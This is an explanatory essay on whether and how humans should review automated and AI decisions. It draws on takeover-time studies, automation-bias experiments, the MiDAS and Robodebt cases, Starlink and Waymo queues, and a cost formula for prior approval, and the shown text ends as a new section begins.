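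The exception for security fixes works only if the tool can identify a release as a security fix. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites a median of 17 days between the release of a fix and the public notice that identifies it as one. Until the notice appears, Dependabot treats the fix like any other new version and holds it for three days. A project that accepts all new versions would therefore typically still get the fix two weeks before the notice. A project that accepts only security fixes would typically wait the full 17 days, which is much longer than the cooldown.

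*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises a different objection, that waiting works only while other people do not wait, because cautious users depend on careless ones to install a bad version, suffer the attack and raise the alarm. This is partly right, but researchers and scanners can examine a new package without running it on a company's systems. Nobody has tested whether they would find malicious versions as quickly if nearly everyone waited. The Linux distribution Debian avoids some of the unfairness by sending new versions first to an edition that it openly calls "unstable", so the people who take the early risk have chosen to do so. The versions normally move on to the next edition after 2 to 10 days.

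## Does more time make human review better?

A three-day wait before installing a new software package works because researchers and scanners examine the package in the meantime. But a reviewer who gets three extra minutes to check a machine's advice may not use them to look for mistakes. Researchers have timed drivers taking back control from automated cars and varied how long people had to judge an AI system's suggestions. Extra time helped in some of these experiments, but usually less than one might expect.

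### How fast drivers take the wheel

Some cars drive themselves on certain roads but signal the driver to take over in situations the system can't handle. Researchers usually measure takeover time from that signal, or from a sudden hazard, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, though the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took about 1.3 seconds longer, and drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment were about a second faster.

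Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies, and Zhang and colleagues quote the review's averages for the four most common deadlines.

| Time the driver had | Average takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
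| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

This makes a margin harder to calculate, because the time drivers need depends partly on the time they have. Drivers with a few seconds to spare check their mirrors or sit up properly before they take the wheel. The 1.14 seconds in the first row is therefore how fast people can move when they must, and they may need much longer to choose the right manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously. They conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a short takeover time.

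Drivers can put their hands on the wheel much sooner than they can understand the traffic. In a 2017 laboratory study, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed people short animated clips of a road and asked them to reconstruct the scene. People needed roughly 7 to 12 seconds to place the surrounding cars well, and about 20 seconds to judge their relative speeds. These times are several times the average takeover time, though they are not a minimum for every handover, because a driver can often brake safely without knowing all of that. Takeover studies are a weak basis for the proposed five-second minimum before using lethal force, because they measure how long people take to make a first movement, not how long they take to make a judgment.

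Eriksson and Stanton also ran a non-urgent experiment of their own. They put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and had them either read a newspaper or watch the automated system until it prompted them to take over. Drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to do so, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, and the newspaper readers were slower and varied more. A designer who doubled the 2.72-second average would allow about 5.4 seconds, a fifth of what the slowest driver took. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers want designers to plan for the whole range of drivers instead of the average. They also warn against using studies of emergencies to set the time for routine handovers, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*.

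Nearly all of these results come from simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, so drivers may feel less need to hurry. But researchers usually left out drivers who never responded, which makes the averages look better than they should.

### What the car does if nobody responds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for these handovers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions. UN treaty records show that the regulation took effect in January 2021, with a speed limit of only 60 km/h.

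After the car signals the driver to take over, it keeps driving and must make its warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first signal. It turns on its hazard lights, normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately, and if a collision is imminent, it brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver.

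At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop at that rate of braking. If a request goes unanswered, the car therefore stops about 19 seconds and 520 metres after issuing it. For a predictable event such as a motorway exit, a car travelling at that speed has to issue the request at least half a kilometre ahead so that it can stop in time.

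The car would already have stopped by the time Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took the wheel. But that driver heard no increasingly insistent alarm, and the regulation has safeguards besides the 10 seconds. The car has to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movements. If it can't confirm this, it warns the driver, and it must request a handover if the warning lasts 15 seconds. As soon as it makes a request, it also switches off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens. These rules shorten the time a driver needs, and the automatic stop is a fallback, although a car stopped in a motorway lane is only roughly safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal to exempt systems approved under a newer UN regulation on automated driving, so the 10-second rule may not apply to every future model.

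### Extra seconds to reject a wrong suggestion

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, even when they have reason to move away from it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and an AI system's suggestion can serve as the anchor. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more time weakens the effect. The researchers asked 47 people online to predict whether school students would pass or fail a course, based on ten facts such as absences and past failures. The participants first practised on 15 students and learned the right answers. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, which was higher than its real accuracy.

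Each participant then judged 36 students with the AI's prediction in view, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so someone who had learned the task had a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. About seven of the other 28 predictions were also wrong, but participants disagreed with the AI in only about 10% of those 28 cases, regardless of the time limit. Extra time seems to have helped only when people knew enough to recognize the AI's mistake.

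The size of the gain is very uncertain. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and given the researchers' margin of error, 15 extra seconds could add between about 2 and 27 percentage points.

A second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether it helps to spend the extra time on the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest. This time the participants saw three facts that the AI did not have. The table shows how often they were right.

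| Group | Time per case | All cases | Cases where the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 18 s | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time varied at random | 10 or 25 s | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 s | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 s | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Giving participants more time when the AI was unsure made almost no difference by itself. It helped when they could also see that the AI was unsure, but no group saw the AI's confidence without getting the extra time, so the experiment can't show how much the time contributed. More worryingly, when the AI was wrong and unsure, people given 25 seconds were right far more often without its prediction than with it (first row). In those cases, hiding the prediction would have helped much more than any of the time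 limits did.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

If the suggestion itself is the problem, a pause before people see it might work better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI suggested answers but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

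Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs that encouraged them to think first. They had to either click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. The table combines the three designs and shows how well participants found the right ingredient.

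| | Right, all meals | Right, when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Designs that encourage thinking first | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Thinking first made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion without making them less accurate overall. But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The 30-second wait did not work measurably better than the button, which took almost no time. Each participant saw only three wrong suggestions with each design, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, the benefit seems to come from forming an opinion before seeing the advice, and a delay is only one way to get people to do that.

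This may also explain a surprising result by Cao and colleagues, described in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). When people had already given their own answer, having less time to revise it usually made them rely on the AI less. People short of time may keep whichever answer they had first, whether their own or the machine's.

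### Faster work with little loss

Swaroop and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which people used on-screen rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. About half saw timers, including one that recommended spending 60 seconds on each alien, though they could take longer. Participants earned half a mark for choosing an inferior medicine.

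| Help from the AI | Timer | Time per alien | Average score | Followed inferior or wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 s | 66% | – |
| None | Yes | 44 s | 51% | – |
| Suggestion shown first | No | 76 s | 77% | 41% |
| Suggestion shown first | Yes | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then suggestion | No | 79 s | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first, then suggestion | Yes | 55 s | 76% | 44% |

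People who saw the suggestion first worked almost twice as fast under the timer and lost only 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, people lost 15 points under the same time pressure. For a task like this one, the extra 35 seconds would be a poor use of a reviewer's time.

But the reviewers also checked less, and the share of flawed suggestions they followed rose by 18 percentage points. Only 40% of the suggestions were flawed, so this affected about 7 answers in every 100. Some of those still earned half a mark, so the average score hardly changed. If each wrong answer were a prescription that could kill a patient, the average score would greatly understate the harm from this change in behaviour.

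In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Once people had worked under the timer, they kept up much the same pace without it. A manager who rushes reviewers in the morning may therefore not get careful checking back just by relaxing the deadline in the afternoon. The experiment lasted only 20 minutes, though, which is too short to measure how long the habit lasts.

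The researchers also split participants by how often they followed flawed suggestions. Under the timer, those who followed them more often scored 55% on hard puzzles when the suggestion came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Those who followed them less often gained no significant accuracy from answering first. This comparison was exploratory and needs a new test, but it suggests that the same extra step can help some reviewers and waste other reviewers' time.

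Spending longer on a case also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which people annotated clinical records with an AI's help. The annotators spent more time on items the AI got wrong, but were still less accurate on those than on the others. They may have noticed that something was wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### Do professionals do better?

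The participants in the AI experiments were mostly online volunteers who earned a few dollars and could lose at most a small bonus. They worked on unfamiliar tasks for less than an hour, and the AI gave them wrong or second-best advice in at least a quarter of cases, far more often than most organisations would accept. A doctor who knows the patient and has half an hour might use the time much better, or might be so used to good advice that checking it seems pointless.

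The second possibility is an example of automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output more than the other evidence justifies. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer aid. When the aid did not report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Both groups had the same accurate gauges.

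Experience reduces reviewers' tendency to follow wrong automated suggestions but does not remove it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. However, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

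Language models may make the problem worse, because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, about 12 minutes each. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output, and they could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who got only correct advice.

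The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. It also did not vary the time, so the doctors might have done even worse with five minutes per case. But 12 minutes and a training course did not make the errors harmless. Models newer than GPT-4o make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot.

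People may also decide in advance how carefully to check. In a study published in 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, and some gave lack of time as a reason. Because the survey relied on self-reports, it can't show whether they would have thought harder with more time.

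### Attention and skill

Giving people ten seconds to respond instead of five also won't help if they don't notice the signal, and people tend to miss more signals after they have been watching for a while. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. A driver who supervises an automated car for hours, or a guard who watches a bank of screens, has a similar task.

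People also search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They had no deadline, but they got used to answering "no" and gave up too soon.

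A reviewer of a very reliable AI system is in the second situation. If the system makes 50 mistakes in 100 cases, a reviewer who misses 7% lets 3.5 through on average. If it makes one mistake in 100 cases, a reviewer who misses 30% lets through 0.3. The more reliable system is still much safer, but the reviewer contributes less to that safety, and the organisation may overestimate how much protection the review provides.

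Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to use extra time well. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, more time per patient would make up for only part of the loss.

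### Evidence the machine did not supply

Even an alert, skilled reviewer can't find a mistake that leaves no trace in what they see. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators could not have learned from the panel light that the valve was open, however long they looked at it. By contrast, Skitka's students could have caught the aid's omissions, because their gauges did not depend on the aid.

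Reviewers of AI systems often have only the system's own account of what it did. Suppose an AI agent prepares 1,000 invoices for payment and makes a mistake in 50 of them, but only 20 of those mistakes are visible in the summaries it gives the reviewer. A reviewer in a hurry might spot half of the visible mistakes and catch 10. With plenty of time, the reviewer might spot 90% of them and catch 18. If the reviewer could open the original invoices, and 45 of the mistakes were visible there, spotting even half would catch 22 or 23. Opening the originals also takes time, so the reviewer might need a longer deadline to do it properly. With the originals and enough time to spot 90% of the visible mistakes, the reviewer would catch about 40.

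## Is the reason for automating speed, or volume?

Checking an invoice against the original takes longer than reading a summary, and an organisation with thousands of invoices may decide that it can't spare the extra time. Its problem is then volume, even though each payment could easily wait another day. Many systems that supposedly need machine speed have the same problem. Michigan and Australia automated accusations that people owed money to the state, although the benefit payments in question were often months or years old. The largest satellite operator often has days to avoid a collision, but it gets so many warnings that it leaves the response to software.

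### Michigan's fraud accusations

During the recession that began in 2007, unemployment in Michigan rose above 14% and claims overwhelmed the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. Michigan Public (2011) reported an audit that put the cost of missed errors and fraud at $260 million. The agency then commissioned software called MiDAS. Its stated aim, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, was to "increase timeliness and quality" in fraud decisions. The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) adds that the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible.

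From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could handle a fraud case from start to finish. It flagged a discrepancy, sent the claimant a questionnaire, applied fixed rules to the answers, issued a notice of fraud and began taking the claimant's tax refunds or wages. Failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. In these cases, no staff member considered whether the claimant had meant to deceive.

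The state later reviewed the cases that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings the state reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Including appeals, the fraud cases from this period involved 49,910 people, and the state began refunding more than $20.8 million. The 93% error rate given in many accounts, including a law review article by Gilman, comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The difference mattered because, as Gilman notes, a fraud finding carried a 400%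 penalty. More than a thousand of the accused went bankrupt.

The second row of the table shows that involving a person was not enough to make the process good, since 44% of its fraud findings were still wrong. Investigators may have received harder cases than the computer handled alone, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped.

None of this was urgent. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the agency, stopped collecting benefits in March 2014. The agency accused him of fraud that December and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 and cleared him only that September. It had taken more than eight months to accuse him, so another week for someone to read the file would have made little difference.

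The volume was also manageable. The state counted about 67,700 fraud cases over 22 months, including appeals. At one hour per case and 150 working hours a month per employee, about 20 people could have checked them all. At four hours per case, the agency would have needed about 80. MiDAS cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, though the system also did other work.

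Removing staff from the decisions also moved the backlog to the state's administrative judges, who faced a growing number of appeals. In August 2015 the agency took back 8,500 cases for its own staff to examine. The same month, it stopped automatic fraud findings, and trained staff have made them since. FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had reviewed 7,328 of the 8,500 cases and upheld only 582.

The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages if they proved that the state had taken their property without due process. It did not decide whether the state had done so. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared the money.

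### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported to the government with their tax records. Recipients reported income every two weeks, but the tax office held yearly totals. The scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported, as Information Age explains.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Their average income over the full year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The person correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the scheme would record A$1,000 of undeclared income in each. MiDAS made a similar mistake. In a progress report on cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) linked 72% of the reversals to averaged quarterly wages.

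The government had used data-matching before Robodebt. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the change was that no person oversaw the result. Staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves, asking employers for pay records if necessary. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt. Australian newspapers reported at the time that the department went from about 20,000 of these checks a year to about 20,000 a week.

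Mortgage Business reports that the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. These totals presumably differ because they count different things.

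A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, found in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some of the debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so the oldest payments were already about five years old when the scheme began.

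It is also doubtful whether the government needed to pursue so many people. The commission heard that welfare fraud was "miniscule" (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). This weakens the case for treating every mismatch as a debt, though it doesn't prove that there was little to recover, because honest mistakes can also cause overpayments.

### A satellite manoeuvre every 76 seconds

Tracking services can often predict days ahead that two objects in orbit will pass close to each other. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a SpaceX Starlink satellite, the first time it had done so for a satellite in a large constellation (ESA, 2019). The two operators had exchanged emails about the approach five days earlier, when the risk looked small. The risk then grew, but SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing later messages.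 The operators had enough time to coordinate, but didn't because the alert failed.

Starlink has since grown to more than 10,000 satellites. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that the satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, puts the total for the full year at over 355,000, more than three times the figure for 2024.

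The number of manoeuvres can grow faster than the fleet because every satellite can meet every other. 100 satellites form 4,950 possible pairs, and 200 form 19,900. SpaceX's caution also adds to the count, since its satellites move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, rather than the usual 1 in 10,000. After an earlier report, de Selding noted in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that a lower threshold made it hard to tell how much more dangerous orbit had become.

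If an analyst spent 15 minutes on each manoeuvre, SpaceX would need about 36 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day. It could probably afford that, but the analysts would mostly see the same tracking data as the software, so it is unclear what they would add. An unnecessary manoeuvre also does limited harm, since it uses some fuel and slightly shortens the satellite's life.

SpaceX also gives speed as a reason for automating. Its *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 in which another company's satellite changed course five hours before passing a Starlink satellite, cutting the expected distance between them from about 9,000 metres to about 60. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour, and SpaceX argues that the response might have failed if it had needed human approval. But a 15-minute approval would still have left more than three and a half hours before the pass. SpaceX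 says other screening systems take several hours, which would have been a much bigger problem. Human approval would have been dangerous mainly if the warning had had to wait in a long queue.

### How a queue forms

Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 20 cases an hour, or one every 3 minutes. If cases arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, the average time between a case's arrival and its decision is

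average time = 1 / (20 − arrivals per hour) hours

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 15 to 19 arrivals increases the work by about a quarter but makes the average case take five times as long, because cases come in bunches. A reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes to decide cases that haven't arrived yet, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up after a bunch.

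The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the average time at 19 arrivals an hour would be about 32 minutes instead of 60. The formula also assumes that no case leaves the queue early and that the reviewer works at the same pace however long the queue gets. The last assumption is doubtful because people in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments worked faster under a timer and followed more of the AI's bad suggestions. A real queue may therefore stay short because the checking gets worse.

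The assumption of independent arrivals fails when one event produces many cases at once. If arrivals jump to 30 an hour for two hours, a reviewer who handles 20 an hour falls 20 cases behind. When arrivals drop back to 15 an hour, the reviewer needs another four hours to clear the backlog.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The message normally arrives within about a quarter of a second, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That evening the cars sent far more requests than usual, and some waited at junctions for an answer.

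Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and that a "concentrated spike" in requests for checks created a backlog. The company had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller and had not adjusted them as it grew. Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator more detail, and the city responded in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines these two accounts.

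| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car | SFMTA |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
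| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problem cars | SFMTA |

Waymo's account of the backlog is plausible, but it understates the disruption. In its December post, Waymo admitted only that delays had added to congestion "in some cases". In January it disclosed that its 829 cars in the area had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes while unable to proceed without help. It fairly noted that not all of these were at dark signals and that in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. But Waymo knew of only two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had records of at least four such incidents. City dispatchers also called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

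The city's records also have gaps, because staff were busy with the emergency. Some later accounts exaggerate. For example, SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops rather than cars.

In early 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that neither Waymo nor six other companies would reveal how often such workers step in, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate its actual queue. As an invented example, suppose ten workers can each answer 60 requests an hour, and 900 requests an hour start arriving at 5:00 p.m. By 5:55 the backlog is 275 requests, and a car that asks then will wait almost 28 minutes for an answer that takes a worker one minute to give.

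A car that waits for an answer in the middle of a junction is not in a safe state. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, called the episode a failure of operational management rather than of software. That seems right, since the company could have suspended its service or added staff before the backlog grew.

### Ways to shorten the queue

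The next table applies four remedies to the reviewer who receives 19 cases an hour and takes an hour, on average, to decide each one.

| Change | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Add a second reviewer who shares the queue | About 4 minutes |
| Check a random half of the cases and let the rest through | About 6 minutes for those checked |
| Take the 2 most urgent cases an hour first | About 6 minutes for those, 66 for the rest |
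| Reduce the number of cases to 15 an hour | 12 minutes |

Adding a reviewer works best here, but each of the two reviewers would be idle more than half the time, and managers tend to see idle staff as waste. After Robodebt, Australia's government created thousands of permanent posts, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). Adding staff for surges is expensive because most of the extra people have nothing to do on an ordinary day. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo could not say how many workers it had added for surges (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*).

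Sampling takes little work and is good at exposing a system that is often wrong. If 85% of the computer's fraud findings in Michigan were mistaken, a careful check of 20 random ones before the notices went out would have found about 17 mistakes. Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including any. Sampling also doesn't help the people whose cases nobody checked, unless someone stops the system when the sample contains too many errors.

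Sorting by stakes helps the urgent cases without delaying the others much, provided someone can tell which are urgent. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a system for this. The right order can also depend on how requests affect each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so staff might have had to free one before another could move.

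A company can reduce the number of cases people must review by having the machine do less or send fewer requests. Waymo has done both. A manager told the hearing that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars no longer need to send a request about each dark traffic light (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One decision about the area replaces hundreds about individual junctions, but a mistake in it would affect every car. Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm in November 2026 and then suspended service at about 11 a.m. Floodwater still stranded at least two cars, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*.

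Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, wants satellite operators to keep their constellations at separate altitudes so that fewer satellites cross paths. He warns that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, which adds up over a million manoeuvres. If that figure were exact and the risks independent, the chance of at least one collision would be about 63%. The true chance is probably lower, because SpaceX often manoeuvres when the risk is already below one in a million. Having fewer close approaches would lower the overall risk, which would remain even if a person or computer approved manoeuvres faster.

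### When volume is a good enough reason

An organisation can have a good reason to automate even if no single decision is urgent, because waiting in a queue can do more harm than an occasional mistake. Suppose 10,000 people who have lost their jobs apply for benefits at once, and staff can decide 1,000 claims a week. The average applicant would wait about five weeks, long enough to miss a month's rent, and the last would wait ten. If a computer approved the 9,000 simplest claims immediately, staff could decide the rest within a week. If 2% of those automatic approvals were wrong, 180 people would get money they weren't due, but thousands would avoid weeks without income.

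Michigan's own agency had a backlog of about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payment in nearly 80% of them, according to an audit that Michigan Capitol Confidential describes. Many of those claims probably came from criminals using stolen identities, but anyone with a genuine claim among them was waiting for money.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had chosen speed earlier in the pandemic. WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021) reports that the agency's leaders told the governor's office in April 2020 that paying quickly would increase the risk of overpaying. The overpayments came to an estimated $3.9 billion. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), the agency replies that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to pay quickly.

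The case for automating on volume is therefore strongest when delay hurts the people whose cases are waiting, someone has measured how often the system is wrong, and its mistakes are easy to correct. Starlink's manoeuvres roughly fit, because an unneeded one wastes only a little fuel. MiDAS and Robodebt do not, because the people they accused lost nothing while a case waited and could lose a great deal if the computer was wrong. A benefits agency can let a computer approve simple claims while staff decide every refusal and every accusation of fraud. Even quick approval can be expensive, as the $3.9 billion shows. The agency then has to ask some people to repay money they have already spent, and those demands also take staff time.

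## How can one calculate whether to act or wait?

A benefits agency that lets a computer approve simple claims accepts some wrong payments so that people don't wait weeks for money. An organisation can put rough prices on both sides of such a trade. Prior approval pays when the loss it prevents is greater than everything it costs:

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·B + c + D(t)

The left side is the average loss that the reviewer prevents. The right side adds up the losses from blocking good actions by mistake, using the reviewer's time and delaying the action.

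### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's records to a new system and flags some old files for permanent deletion because they appear to be duplicates. The move stops until a reviewer approves or rejects the deletion, then continues either way.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the deletion is wrong | 2% |
| d | Chance that the reviewer catches a wrong deletion | 60% |
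| L | Loss avoided by catching it | £50,000 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer blocks a right deletion | 5% |
| B | Storage cost saved by a right deletion | £200 |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's time | £15 |
| t | Time until the reviewer answers | 20 minutes |

The review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × £50,000 = £600. Blocked deletions cost 0.98 × 0.05 × £200 = £9.80, and the reviewer costs £15. At night, when a minute's delay costs £2, the total cost is about £65, so the review is well worth it. During the day, when staff are waiting for the new system and a minute's delay costs £40, the total is about £825, which is more than the review saves. The review breaks even when a minute's delay costs about £29.

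At £40 a minute, the review would still be worthwhile if the answer came within about 14 minutes, so the company could keep the review by answering six minutes sooner. Those 14 minutes have to include any wait in the reviewer's queue. The company could also make the delay cheaper if the agent could move other records in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system in which an agent carries on with other tasks while it waits for approval of one action. A minute's delay might then cost nearer £2 than £40, even during the day.

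In this example, the delay stops costing money once the reviewer decides, even if they reject the action. In other cases the harm continues until someone acts, as when a patient with sepsis waits for antibiotics. Blocking a right action is then at least as bad as delaying it, so B must be at least as large as D(t).

### When someone can undo the action

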